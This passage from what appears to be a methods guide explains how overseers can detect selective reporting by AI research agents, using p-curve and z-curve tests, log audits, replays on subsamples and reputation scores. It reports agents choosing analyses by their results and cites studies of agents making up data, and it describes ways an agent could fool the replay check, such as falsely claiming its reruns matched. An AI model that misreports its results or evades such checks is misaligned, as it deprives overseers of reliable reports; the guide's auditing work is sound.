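Simonsohn's reply is convincing for someone who runs a single p-curve, but less so for an overseer with many agents. Suppose 40 agents each have ten significant results from studies with 35% power. The chance that at least one agent's record contains a p-value between .04988 and .05 is more than one in three. The overseer should therefore run both versions and check whether the verdict stays the same without the largest and smallest p-values, because a verdict that depends on one result is not a good reason to flag or clear an agent.

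The two sides also disagree about using the p-curve to estimate average power. Morey and Davis-Stober describe a case in which the true average is 66% but the estimate approaches 87% as the number of studies grows. Simonsohn says he and his colleagues had published a very similar case in 2018. He attributes the bias to a few studies with extremely high power, and reports little or no bias in other simulations where power varied widely. An agent's record could easily include a few studies with extremely high power, so the estimate is a poor basis for an excess-significance test.

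### Z-curve analyses of individual researchers

Schimmack's analyses of individual psychologists are the closest human precedent for testing one agent's record. His method, z-curve, converts each p-value to a z-score, so .05 becomes 1.96. It then fits the mixture of high-powered and low-powered studies that best reproduces the distribution of the significant z-scores. The model allows for the missing null results, so it adjusts for the inflated estimates.

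Z-curve uses this mixture to estimate the expected discovery rate, the share of all the researcher's tests, including unreported ones, that should be significant. If the share of significant results in the published record is much higher than this estimate, null results are probably missing. This comparison is an excess-significance test that estimates power from the shape of the p-value distribution.

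*Personalized P-Values for Social/Personality Psychologists* (2021) applies the method to 410 researchers. One of them had 246 significant results among 317, a discovery rate of 78%. A discovery rate D also limits the share of significant results that can be false positives:

maximum share = .05 × (1 − D) / (.95 × D)

The maximum occurs when every real effect gives a significant result. It is 1.5% for a discovery rate of 78% and 12% for a discovery rate of 30%. *Men are created equal, p-values are not* (2021) proposes using these estimates to set each researcher's significance threshold, so that researchers with weaker records need smaller p-values.

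An overseer who copied this proposal could penalise agents for working on hard questions. To keep the maximum share of false positives below 5% at the usual threshold, an agent needs a discovery rate of at least 51%. An honest agent at the earlier base rate of 30% would therefore need a stricter threshold. Readers who want few false positives may still sensibly use one, but an agent's need for a stricter threshold is not evidence about its honesty.

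Erik (2026) argues in *Concerns about the z-curve method* that z-curve has similar problems to the p-curve. He quotes Morey's complaint that researchers often check such methods with only a few simulations. *Is z-curve just another p-curve* (2026) responds that Schimmack and his colleagues designed z-curve for studies with different levels of power, which the p-curve handles poorly. The p-curve predicted that 91% of the replications in the 2015 psychology project would succeed, but only 36% did. According to Schimmack, simulations show that z-curve's confidence intervals perform well with at least 100 significant results. An honest agent with a 30% positive rate would need more than 330 questions to produce that many.

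Even with 100 significant results, the expected discovery rate is hard to estimate, because each false positive implies about 19 null results that the analyst may never see. A few false positives can therefore determine whether a researcher appears to have hidden anything. If all 100 results come from studies with 80% power, the expected discovery rate is 80%, but it falls to 46% if five of them are false positives and to 32% if ten are.

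Some of Schimmack's analyses also use software to extract p-values from articles, which picks up tests unrelated to the main hypotheses. An overseer can avoid this by recording each agent's headline result. With a complete register, the overseer can also count the missing results directly, so z-curve is most useful when the register has gaps.

### Choosing a test

The table summarises what each test can detect, assuming that the agent's results are independent.

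| How the agent selects | P-curve | Bump below .05 | Upper limits on the curve | Excess significance | Z-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides null results | No | No | Sometimes, if it reports some null results | Yes, with a good estimate of power | Yes, with many results |
| Reports the smallest of several independent p-values | No, and may suggest a real effect | No | Yes, if few effects are real | Yes, if the share of real effects is also known | Possibly, with many results |
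| Tries closely related analyses until p < .05 | Yes, if few effects are real | Yes, if few effects are real | Sometimes | Weakly, because the search adds few positives | Possibly, with many results |

One agent's results are often not independent, because it may test several questions on the same dataset or reuse the same faulty code. Suppose the 20 tests with a power of .5 come from four datasets, five from each, and results from the same dataset have a correlation of .3. The probability of 18 or more significant results then rises from .0002 to about .01, which is no longer low enough to flag one agent out of 40.

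Dependence can also make false positives look like real effects. If an unusual sample gives one very small p-value, other tests on the same data will tend to give small p-values too. Suppose an agent has 30 significant results from six datasets, with the same correlation between their scores and no true effects. The 2015 version of the p-curve test would then wrongly indicate real effects about 13% of the time instead of 5%. One dataset can also produce several p-values just below .05, creating a bump there. Dependence can make z-curve's confidence intervals too narrow as well.

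The simplest solution is to use only one headline p-value from each dataset, chosen by a rule the overseer fixes in advance. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with a different rule, such as taking the last p-value in each report instead of the first, to see whether the conclusion changes. But with one p-value per dataset, an agent that ran 20 tests on four datasets would have only four p-values, too few for any of these methods to detect moderate selection.

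## Checking a flagged agent through its logs and replays

An unusual record can have an innocent explanation, so an overseer who has flagged an agent should next find out how it got its results. The easiest source to check is the agent's log, which records every message it wrote, every command it ran and every output it received.

### Comparing the log with the report

The overseer first lists every analysis in the log that produced an estimate, with its outcome, sample, control variables and p-value, and then marks the ones that appear in the report. Omitting an analysis is not suspicious in itself, because the agent may have had a reason that would apply whatever the result, such as having used the wrong variable. It is more suspicious if the agent dropped a sound regression just after seeing a p-value of .3, or rechecked its code only when a result was null.

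To measure how much the logs help, Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether AI-generated research contained the faults they were studying, such as choosing which experiments to report based on their results. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, little better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The logs helped it detect the selection of datasets, metrics and results. The code mainly helped it find programs that did not do what the paper described.

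An accuracy of 74% is too low to settle a case with one audit. Luo and colleagues also report an F1 score of .75, which combines the share of faults that the auditor found with the share of its alarms that were correct. If half of the cases contained a fault, the two figures imply that the auditor caught about 78% of the faulty cases and wrongly flagged about 30% of the sound ones. About 22% of such an auditor's alarms would be correct if one agent in ten reported selectively, compared with about 72% if half did. This is a good reason to audit agents that another test has already flagged.

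Shah presented the team's findings at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in May 2026. According to Library Learning Space (2026), he reported that both systems had made up data and p-hacked, and that the misbehaviour took a lot of investigation to find. The talk covered the same two systems as the 2025 preprint, so it provides no evidence of how well a log audit works on newer agents.

An auditor will also find many faults unrelated to selection. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes an experiment in which researchers annotated every step of 619 scientific reasoning tasks. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and made claims without any supporting evidence in 53%. An auditor who counted every such lapse would flag most agents, so the audit should count only lapses that favour one kind of result.

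One simple check is to rank the reported p-value among those in the log. If an agent runs six comparable analyses for each report and chooses which one to report without regard to the results, the reported p-value will be the smallest about one time in six. The probability that it is the smallest in at least six of ten reports is then about .002.

However, an honest agent can fail this check. More precise analyses tend to give smaller p-values when there is a real effect, and a competent agent would choose them for their precision. To tell whether the agent chose an analysis for its precision or for its small p-value, the overseer needs to know what the agent would have chosen if the same analysis had given a worse result, and the log of a single run can't show that.

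### What a complete log still misses

Gunsilius and colleagues describe an agent that studies the minimum wage and can test its effect on either teenagers or adults. Suppose the agent looks at a table of average employment, sees a larger change among teenagers, and runs a single regression, on teenagers. The report includes the only test in the log, but the p-value is too small because the agent would have tested adults if their employment had changed more.

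An agent may also make many of its choices in reasoning that the overseer cannot read. Gunsilius and colleagues classified the steps in the logs of 2,944 reruns of their minimum-wage reanalysis. About 98% of the agents ran an analysis before writing any script, and about 23.5% edited the script for their final analysis after they had begun writing the report. Gunsilius and colleagues also counted the steps in which agents compared results, but this count is a lower bound because OpenAI's models return summaries of their reasoning instead of the full text.

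For similar reasons, an overseer cannot correct a p-value by counting the tests in the log. In the same reanalysis, GPT-6.1-Sol corrected for 26 tests, but that list did not cover everything Sol might have reported. Between 25% and 36% of its reruns chose an analysis outside the list, and the reruns reported 129 different analyses in all. The correction was also too severe, because it left no support for a finding that should have a p-value of about .053, according to the method that Gunsilius and colleagues propose instead.

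### The replay method

Auditors can rerun a flagged agent on altered versions of the data and see whether it chooses the same analysis when the result looks worse.

1. Keep the agent's original instructions, the program it saved for its chosen analysis, and the p-value it reported, u.
2. Draw random subsamples of the data and run the saved program, unchanged, on each.
3. Sort the subsamples into a favourable group, where the p-value is at or below u, and an unfavourable group, where it is above u.
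4. Restart the agent on subsamples from each group, with its original instructions and no memory of earlier runs.
5. Count how often it chooses the original analysis. Call the rate a1 in the favourable group and a0 in the unfavourable group.
6. Calculate the corrected p-value:

corrected p = u·a1 / (u·a1 + (1 − u)·a0)

Two analyses count as the same if they test the same hypothesis with the same statistical model. Their outcome, population, control variables and exclusions must match, but their code and wording may differ.

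The formula follows from the fact that p-values are uniformly distributed when the true effect is zero. In that case, the original analysis gives a p-value at or below u with probability u, and the agent then chooses that analysis with probability a1. The p-value is above u with probability 1 − u, and the agent then chooses the analysis with probability a0. The denominator is the total probability that the agent reports this analysis, and the corrected p-value is the share of those reports in which the result looks at least as good as the original. The formula uses u instead of the observed share of favourable subsamples because a real effect would make that share larger.

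The selection multiplier, λ, is the corrected p-value divided by u. It measures how many times as likely the agent is to choose the analysis when the result looks favourable as it is overall. If a1 and a0 are equal, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. If the agent never chooses the analysis when the result is worse, the corrected p-value is 1. A λ below 1 means the agent tends to avoid the analysis when its result is favourable, so an overseer who suspects a preference for null results could look for values below 1.

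Running the saved program takes very little compute compared with running the agent, so the overseer can sort thousands of subsamples before rerunning the agent. Gunsilius and colleagues also use a small pilot to decide how to divide the reruns between the two groups, which reduced the number they needed by a factor of three to five. They leave the pilot out of the final estimate. The overseer should fix the number of reruns after the pilot, because adding more until the result crosses a threshold is itself a kind of selection.

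### Why the method uses subsamples

Statisticians usually resample data with the bootstrap, which draws rows with replacement, so some rows appear more than once. The duplicates are harmless for a fixed program, but an agent can notice them and change its behavior. Even if the overseer draws only 200 rows from 2,000, fewer than one bootstrap sample in 10,000 will have no repeats. Drawing without replacement avoids this problem and produces what looks like an ordinary smaller dataset.

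Agents do react to such details. In early experiments, Gunsilius and colleagues left the original sample size in the data's documentation. The agents noticed that it didn't match their subsample and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two. The documentation now has to match each subsample.

Small subsamples have another advantage. The agent chose this analysis on the original dataset, which may have features that made the analysis attractive, and large subsamples would share those features. Gunsilius and colleagues prove that the resulting distortion disappears as the subsample becomes a smaller share of the data, but their guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. If the agent chooses an analysis 10% of the time, subsamples of a tenth of the data could still distort that rate by 34 percentage points in the worst case. The actual distortion is probably much smaller, but the evidence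 for that comes from simulations.

The overseer must also sample whole independent units. For survey data from 46 countries, Gunsilius and colleagues sampled countries and kept every respondent in each. The method does not yet cover time series or spatial data, where neighbouring observations depend on each other.

### The minimum-wage and immigration cases

In the minimum-wage reanalysis, GPT-6-Luna reported that the increase had raised employment by 2.97 full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant, with u = .0252. Luna chose its original analysis in 143 of 1,135 favourable reruns (12.6%) and 133 of 1,850 unfavourable ones (7.2%). The corrected p-value is

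(.0252 × .126) / (.0252 × .126 + .9748 × .072) = .043

and λ is .043/.0252, or 1.72 before rounding.

The table gives the results for other agents on the same data and for Luna's analysis of immigration and welfare. The bounds are one-sided 95% limits that allow for the limited number of reruns.

| Agent and data | Reported p | a1 | a0 | λ (lower bound) | Corrected p (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
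| GPT-6-Luna, minimum wage | .025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 (1.43) | .043 (.052) |
| GPT-6.1-Terra, minimum wage | .028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 (1.57) | .051 (.058) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, minimum wage | .027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 (1.68) | .053 (.062) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, minimum wage | .041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 (0.98) | .041 (.042) |
| GPT-6-Luna, immigration | .0123 | 15.8% | 6.4% | 2.42 (above 1) | .0299 (below .05) |

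All three OpenAI agents selected which result to report, and none of their minimum-wage findings remains clearly significant after the correction. Sonnet's finding needs no correction because its choice of analysis did not depend on the result.

Luna selected more strongly in the immigration case, where it estimated that support for helping the unemployed was 4.6 points lower, on a 100-point scale, for each additional 10 percentage points of immigrants in the population. That finding stays significant after correcting for the selection. A selected result can still be right, so an overseer should check separately whether the agent selected it, using λ, and how much evidence is left after allowing for the selection, using the corrected p-value.

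The minimum-wage reruns also produced nearly 3,000 p-values from one agent, far more than its ordinary record would contain. They bunched visibly just below .05. Gunsilius and colleagues substituted the rerun agents' choices into the original analysis step by step, and traced most of the bunching to the search for a specification, including the choice of how to measure employment. They also ran the original analysis on the same subsamples, so it serves as a baseline. An overseer shouldn't apply the usual tests for bunching to these p-values as if they were independent, because they all come from overlapping parts of one dataset.

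### How well the correction works

To check the method against a known answer, Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna a menu of 108 regressions and explicit rules for choosing among them. They could then calculate the exact correction by applying each rule to 20,000 subsamples. When Luna had to report one fixed regression, λ was 1.00. When it had to report the most negative result, the correction raised the p-value from .026 to .035, compared with an exact value of .038. Under the strictest rule, Luna dropped the regression unless it was both negative and significant, and the correction raised the p-value to .366, compared with an exact .350.

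The method was also tested on agents that chose freely. A corrected result counts as significant only if the upper bound on the corrected p-value is below .05.

| Data | Significant as reported | Significant after correction | Test fixed in advance | Reruns per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% expected | 640 |
| Real, with a treatment that had no effect | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% expected | 240 |
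| Simulated, 6.2-point effect | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% | 240 |
| Simulated, 9.6-point effect | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% | 240 |

The first row covers 99 datasets, so 5.1% is five false positives, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. Each dataset had 640 reruns, with 240 in the favourable group and 400 in the unfavourable one. With only 40 reruns in the favourable group and 200 in the unfavourable one, the rate was 2.0%.

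The correction reduces power considerably when the effect is moderate. Part of the loss comes from Luna's choices, because its chosen analyses were significant only 67.9% of the time on new data with the 6.2-point effect. The correction lowers that to 49.5%. Correcting for the number of tests can reduce power more. Sol's own inconsistent corrections kept 30 of the 49 real effects it had found with the same analysis, while a correction based on the p-values Sol had reported for that analysis when there was no effect kept 39.

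The corrected p-value is often a poor estimate even when the test works. In the simulations without effects, its 95% interval averaged .71 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Luna rarely repeated an analysis unless the result was significant. It chose the same analysis in 10.1% of favourable reruns and 0.31% of unfavourable ones. With so few matches in the unfavourable group, a0 is hard to measure. The evidence of selection was still strong, with a median λ of 19 and a typical interval from 7.2 to 44.

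Milder selection takes more reruns to detect. At the rates in Luna's minimum-wage case, the overseer would need about 375 reruns in each group for an 80% chance of showing that λ is above 1, compared with about 135 in each group at the rates in the immigration case. By comparison, Gunsilius and colleagues used 24,440 reruns to check the 102 real datasets.

These checks cover only one analysis of one dataset. To judge an agent's general habits, the overseer should replay several of its positive reports, chosen at random rather than because they look suspicious. But if the overseer replays ten honest reports with a 95% bound for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to show selection. A 99.5% bound for each report lowers that chance to about 5%.

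### Whether the agent describes its analysis truthfully

The method depends on knowing which analysis the agent chose. In the immigration case, Gunsilius and colleagues asked the agent after each rerun to describe its analysis. They then showed it the description of the original analysis and asked whether the two were the same. They call the assumption that these answers can be trusted "trust your agent". It makes sense for researchers correcting the p-values of an agent they already rely on, but less sense for an overseer, who uses the method because they suspect the agent.

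An agent could hide its selection by falsely claiming that its choice of analysis in a rerun matched the original. Suppose it reported a p-value of .02 and actually chooses the same analysis in 40% of favourable reruns and 5% of unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value should be .14 and λ should be 7. If the agent falsely claims a match in half of the reruns where it chose a different analysis, the two rates become 70% and 52.5%. The corrected p-value is then .026 and λ is 1.3, so the agent looks almost honest.

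In the minimum-wage case, Gunsilius and colleagues had Sol, rather than Luna, judge the matches. Sol compared the original description with those from the reruns and could mark a comparison as unresolved, which it did in 15 of 3,000 reruns. Using a separate judge prevents an agent from distorting the count by misjudging its own matches. But Sol had instructions to compare the descriptions and not to infer anything from the code, so it could not have noticed if Luna had described an analysis that Luna had not run.

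An overseer should therefore give the reviewer the saved programs as well as the descriptions. It also helps to run the original program and the rerun's program on the same few datasets. If their estimates differ, the reviewer should reject the match unless the two programs estimate the same model in different ways. Luna and Sol both come from OpenAI, and a reviewer from another provider would be less likely to share the agent's mistakes.

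Agents that intend to mislead might also behave better if they recognised a replay. Gunsilius and colleagues gave each rerun a fresh copy of the workspace with no trace of the other runs, and the immigration logs contained no sign that the agents had noticed the missing countries. Disguising the data is harder, since Sonnet named the original minimum-wage study in 18.7% of its reruns and in 10.6% of reruns with disguised data. This made little difference to λ, but Sonnet had no selection to hide in that case.

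A truthful agent can pass a replay with a misleading result. If an operator looks at the data and then tells the agent to test the one outcome that looks promising, every rerun will test that outcome. Both rates will be 100% and λ will be 1, because the operator chose the outcome before the agent started. The method assumes that whoever wrote the instructions had not seen the data. It also assumes that the chosen test would be sound if fixed in advance. For example, an agent that always treats pupils in the same class as independent will have a λ of 1 but produce far too many false positives.

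### Stable choices and recurring analyses

The correction also requires the agent to select about as strongly on small subsamples as it does on the full dataset. This can fail because weaker evidence changes which results stand out to the agent. If the programme has a real effect on earnings that is three standard errors from zero in the full data, the effect will average only about one standard error from zero in subsamples a tenth of the size. An agent that would usually lead with earnings on the full data might then lead with something else on most subsamples, and the multiplier could be too high or too low. A multiplier that is too high merely makes the corrected test too cautious, but with one that is too low, selection goes undetected, and adding reruns will not help because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

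The overseer can roughly gauge the problem by repeating the replay with subsamples of two different sizes. If λ differs greatly between them, the result for the full dataset is doubtful. Larger subsamples resemble the full dataset more closely, but they also retain more of the features that led to the original choice.

Finally, the agent must choose the original analysis often enough for the reruns to find it again. Luna's request in the simulations was open-ended, and in 19 of the 99 datasets without effects, none of the 640 reruns repeated the original analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues count these cases as not significant, which lowers the false-positive rate and explains part of the method's success in that experiment. For an overseer, a failed replay is not evidence of selection, but it does not clear the agent.

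An agent could escape the check by varying something trivial, such as one control variable, because strict matching would then treat every run as a different analysis. The overseer could instead match only on the outcome and population. More reruns would match, but λ would then measure only how the agent selects outcomes and populations, and nobody has validated the correction for this looser definition. Narrow instructions help more because they leave the agent fewer analyses to choose from.

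### The m-value

Agentic Bootstrap, the procedure for generating many plausible analyses of the same data, offers a different check, the m-value, which measures how unusual a result is among those analyses. The overseer runs agents with varied instructions on the full dataset and collects every analysis they try. The m-value is twice the share of those analyses with results at least as high as the reported one, or twice the share with results at least as low, whichever is smaller.

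Gunsilius and colleagues calculated the m-value for Luna's immigration finding. They used the logs of 60 runs, which contained 811 analyses. The instructions for these runs came from teams that favoured immigration, opposed it or took no side. About 12% of the analyses gave a result at least as negative as Luna's, so the m-value was an unremarkable .23. However, the replay of the same finding gave a λ of 2.42.

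The two results are compatible because the m-value is computed by varying the instructions on fixed data, whereas a replay varies the data and keeps the instructions fixed. Luna's finding was ordinary among the analyses agents try on these data, but Luna was still more likely to report it when it looked strong. If most agents select the same way, the selected result will look typical by its m-value. Conversely, an honest agent that uses an unusual but better method may get a very low m-value.

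The m-value also depends on which instructions the overseer includes. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views could make a strongly negative result look less unusual, even though the result and the data would be the same. Newer models hardly respond to assigned political views, so varying those views may no longer reveal the full range of defensible analyses.

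The m-value is still useful when the overseer cannot rerun the flagged agent, for example because its provider has withdrawn the model. Other agents can supply the alternative analyses, so the overseer needs only the data and the reported result. A low m-value is then a reason to check the log, which may show why the agent chose such an unusual analysis.

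## Turning test results into a reputation score

A reputation score is a running estimate of how reliable an agent's reports are. The tests produce flags, p-values and selection multipliers, but a reader wants to know how much to trust a report.

### What a flag means

Suppose an overseer tests 1,000 agents, of which 2% report selectively. The test catches 80% of the selective agents and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, so it flags 16 selective agents and 49 honest ones. A flagged agent therefore has only about a 25% chance (16/65) of being selective.

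The overseer then gives the flagged agents a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors are independent, about 13 selective agents and 2.5 honest ones fail again, so an agent that fails both has an 84% chance of being selective. An agent that fails the first test but passes the second has about a 6% chance of being selective.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that 2% of agents are selective, which is a guess. If 20% were, an agent with a single flag would have an 80% chance of being selective. The 20% assumption may be more realistic for agents whose instructions ask for a compelling finding, given how often the agents in the experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues led with a false one.

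Two tests on the same record have correlated errors. If an honest agent happens to get several extra false positives, they will put it above the limit on a control-limit plot and make it more likely to fail an excess-significance test. Suppose that, among agents that fail the first test, half of the honest ones and 90% of the selective ones also fail the second. An agent that fails both then has only a 37% chance of being selective.

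Running the second test on new questions removes the shared luck, but an innocent fault, such as standard errors that are always too small, can still recur. A replay would not flag an agent for that fault. The best second test therefore uses new data and has different weaknesses from the first.

### A score from replication checks

Agents differ by degrees, which a yes-or-no flag doesn't capture. To measure how well an agent's reports replicate, the overseer can pick some of them at random, including null results, and rerun the saved programs unchanged on fresh data of the same size. A check succeeds if the new and reported estimates differ by no more than 1.28 times the standard error of their difference. An honest agent should pass about 80% of these checks, whatever questions it studies, because sampling error alone will push the estimates further apart the other 20% of the time.

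With the standard error of 2.2 points from the earlier trials of the useless employment programme, an agent whose estimates are 5 points too high on average would pass only about 37% of its checks. Suppose it passes 4 out of 10. Because ten checks are few, it makes sense for the overseer to combine the pass rate of .40 with what is already known about such agents.

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to do this. It describes uncertainty about a rate between 0 and 1, and Beta(8, 2) is equivalent to having already seen ten checks, eight of them successful. With this starting point, or prior, the score is

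score = (8 + successes) / (10 + checks)

For the agent with 4 successes in 10 checks, this gives 12/20, or .60. The 95% interval runs from about .38 to .80, so the agent could still be honest. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed scores of this kind for online commerce.

The prior pulls the scores of agents with few checks towards the average. An agent with 2 successes in 5 checks scores .67, and one with 40 in 100 scores .44, although both passed 40% of their checks. This prevents a couple of unlucky checks from giving a new agent a very low score.

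The strength of the prior should depend on how much agents differ. If nearly all of them pass close to 80% of their checks, a stronger prior such as Beta(80, 20) is appropriate, and 4 successes in 10 would lower the score only to .76. The overseer can estimate both parameters of the prior from the spread of success rates among agents that already have many checks.

An agent can get a low score without having selected its results, because a program that works only on the original data would also fail the tests. The cause matters to an overseer deciding what to fix, but less to a reader deciding whether to rely on the report.

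### Changes of model and the level of the score

ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out that the Beta model assumes a fixed probability of success. An agent's probability can change suddenly when its provider updates the model. Suppose an agent passed 40 of 50 checks before an update and 2 of 5 after it. If all the checks count equally, its score is .77. If the overseer divides the old counts by ten, the old record counts as 4 passes in 5 checks, and the score drops to .70.

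Another approach is to reduce the weight of old results gradually. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses an exponential moving average, in which each new result replaces a fixed share of the old score. This lets an agent recover from past errors. But if each new result has a weight of 10%, the score never contains more information than about 19 checks, however long the agent has behaved consistently. If the overseer knows the date of each update, discounting old results only when something changes seems better.

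It is hard to say in advance how much to discount a reputation score after a model swap. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same persona and memories and put each under pressure to break workplace rules. The models complied in 97.1% (Gemma), 94.5% (DeepSeek) and 93.8% (GLM) of runs. Swapping GLM for DeepSeek made no clear difference. Swaps involving Gemma did, although the gap between Gemma and DeepSeek was barely significant and probably would not survive a correction for three comparisons. Asking the agents did not reveal these differences, because every model professed a strong commitment to the rules in every run.

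These differences are small and concern rule-following on multiple-choice questions. The persona effect that disappeared between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.5 was much larger and more closely related to selective reporting. It is therefore safer to discount the old model's record heavily by default. The overseer can restore some of that record's weight if the new model passes a similar share of its checks to the old one.

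A reputation score should be assigned to the combination of model, instructions and tools, rather than to the model alone, the instructions alone or a single running copy. In the same experiment, the persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had little or no effect on the other two models. Instructions that work on one model may therefore not work on another, and a model's average may not predict how it behaves under particular instructions.

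A model's general record is still useful as a prior. If other agents built on the same model pass about 70% of their checks, a new agent could start from Beta(7, 3) instead of Beta(8, 2).

Separate copies of the same agent can share a score as long as they are running the same instructions. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent that lost its assigned identity on its second turn because the software stopped supplying the system prompt, although the agent still had access to the earlier conversation. The overseer should therefore check that the registered instructions were in force throughout each run. A copy that accumulates its own memories needs a separate record once those memories can affect its analyses.

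*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) takes a different view of identity. It defines an agent as its identity, memory and code, which persist when its model is replaced, but accepts that the model shapes current behaviour. A lasting identity helps to establish who is responsible for an agent, but predicting how well its next report will hold up requires taking the model into account.

### Weighting agents in pooled evidence

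When several agents estimate the same effect, a reader can combine their estimates into a weighted average, with

weight = 1 / (s² + b²)

where s is the estimate's standard error and b is the estimated size of the agent's bias. The replication checks provide b, as the average difference between the reported and fresh estimates. This is one reason to check null reports as well as positive ones, since even an honest agent's significant estimates are too high on average.

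Suppose ten agents evaluate the useless employment programme in separate trials, each with a standard error of 2.2 points, and the selective agents' estimates are 5 points too high on average. An honest agent's weight is 1/2.2², or .207, and a selective agent's is 1/(2.2² + 5²), or .034, about a sixth as much. The table shows the average pooled estimate in points, when the true effect is zero.

| Selective agents | Unweighted mean | Weighted mean | Median |
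|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 6 of 10 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The weighted mean does best, but some of the bias remains. Adding b² to the variance suits errors that could go in either direction, because they tend to cancel out across agents. But the selective agents' errors all go in the same direction, so adding more agents doesn't remove the bias. With 50 honest and 50 selective agents, the weighted mean would average 0.7 points, about 2.4 times its calculated standard error, and the programme would appear to work.

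If the direction of the bias is known, the reader should subtract the bias before pooling. Ten checks estimate this agent's bias at 5 points, with a standard error of about 1 point. The reader can subtract the 5 points and set b to 1 to account for the remaining uncertainty. The agent's data then still count, with a weight of .171. The correction works only if the bias on the new question is similar to the bias in the checks, which is doubtful when the agent reports more selectively on some questions than on others.

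The median requires no estimate of bias, and a single extreme value can hardly move it. A mean offers little protection against such values, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows in a study of ERC-8004, a public registry in which almost anyone can rate an AI agent. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. An attacker has to corrupt about half of the ratings to move a median arbitrarily far.

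But the median's standard error is about 25% larger than the mean's when all the agents are honest and equally precise. When most agents are selective, the median falls among the selective estimates, as in the table's last row. The median makes sense when the overseer has few checks and has reason to believe that most agents are honest. A large gap between the median and the weighted mean is a reason to recheck the estimates of b.

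All these methods also assume that the agents' errors are independent, so several copies of one agent working on the same dataset should not count as separate evidence.

### Agreement, anomalies and checks against the world

Many reputation systems for language-model agents rely on the opinions of other agents. In *DRF* (2025), agents rate one another's work, and ratings from agents with good reputations count for more. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) has agents judge each other's past behaviour on a scale from −1 to 1. Such scores are easy to collect and can be computed without knowing the correct answers. However, they measure peer approval, and agents with the same bias may approve of each other's mistakes.

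A score could instead be based on statistical anomalies, such as a high rate of positive results or a left-skewed p-curve. This approach also works without knowing the correct answers, and it can expose a habit that no single report would reveal. But it does not show whether the agent's findings are true, and it can penalise an honest agent whose studies have more statistical power than those of its peers.

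An overseer can check results against the world by comparing them with fresh data or by giving agents tasks whose answers it knows. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) does this with warm-up questions. Each agent's initial trust weight is the square of its accuracy on them, so an agent that is right 80% of the time starts with a weight of 0.64. Squaring widens the gap between good and bad agents, but with only a few questions it would also magnify differences due to luck.

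Only checks against the world can reveal a bias that most of the agents share, so the reputation score should be based on them. These checks also take the most resources. The overseer needs about ten to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, an agent that passes 40% of them from an honest one, and about 35 if the agent passes 60%. Anomalies can help the overseer decide which reports to check further, but those extra checks should be left out of the score, because counting failures among an agent's most suspicious reports would understate how reliable the rest of its work is.

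### Inferring error rates from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) uses agreement in a more sophisticated way to estimate how often observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true answers.

1. Guess the true answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these guesses to estimate how often the rater gives each answer when another is correct.
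3. Recalculate the probability of each possible true answer, giving more influence to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

This can improve on a majority vote. Suppose agent A is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, while B and C are each right 70% of the time. If A says yes and the others say no, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, yes has a 62% chance of being correct.

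With three agents, a short calculation shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. If the agents make their mistakes independently, and are equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, then any two of them with accuracies a₁ and a₂ satisfy

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

A should agree with B 66% of the time and with C 66% of the time, and B should agree with C 58% of the time. The left-hand sides are .32, .32 and .16. Multiplying A's two figures and dividing by the third gives .64, which is (2a − 1)² for agent A. Its accuracy is therefore .90, as it should be, and nobody had to know a single correct answer. (The calculation also assumes that the agents do better than chance.)

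Now suppose that B and C are copies, so they agree with each other 100% of the time. Each is still right 70% of the time and still agrees with A 66% of the time. The same calculation gives B and C an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 66%. A, the best agent, gets the lowest score, and whenever it disagrees with the copies, the method counts their answer as correct.

The method therefore rewards agents for a shared error whenever they agree more often than their accuracy would predict. This could happen if several AI research agents search the same dataset and report the same false positive. The method would treat the finding as true, and an honest agent that reported a null result would appear to have missed a real effect.

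Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that such errors are common enough to matter. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. Across four datasets, the panel was less accurate than independent judges would have been. Established methods, including Dawid and Skene's, closed at most 11% of that gap, even when given the correct answers.

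An overseer can make the method safer by including known-null tasks and tasks with planted effects, and fixing their answers rather than inferring them from the agents' votes. The method then estimates each agent's error rates partly from known answers. Copies of one agent should count as a single rater. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using trusted examples to choose the voting method before applying it to new data, because the best method depends on whether most judges share an error or only a small group does.

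### Tests of reputation scores among language-model agents

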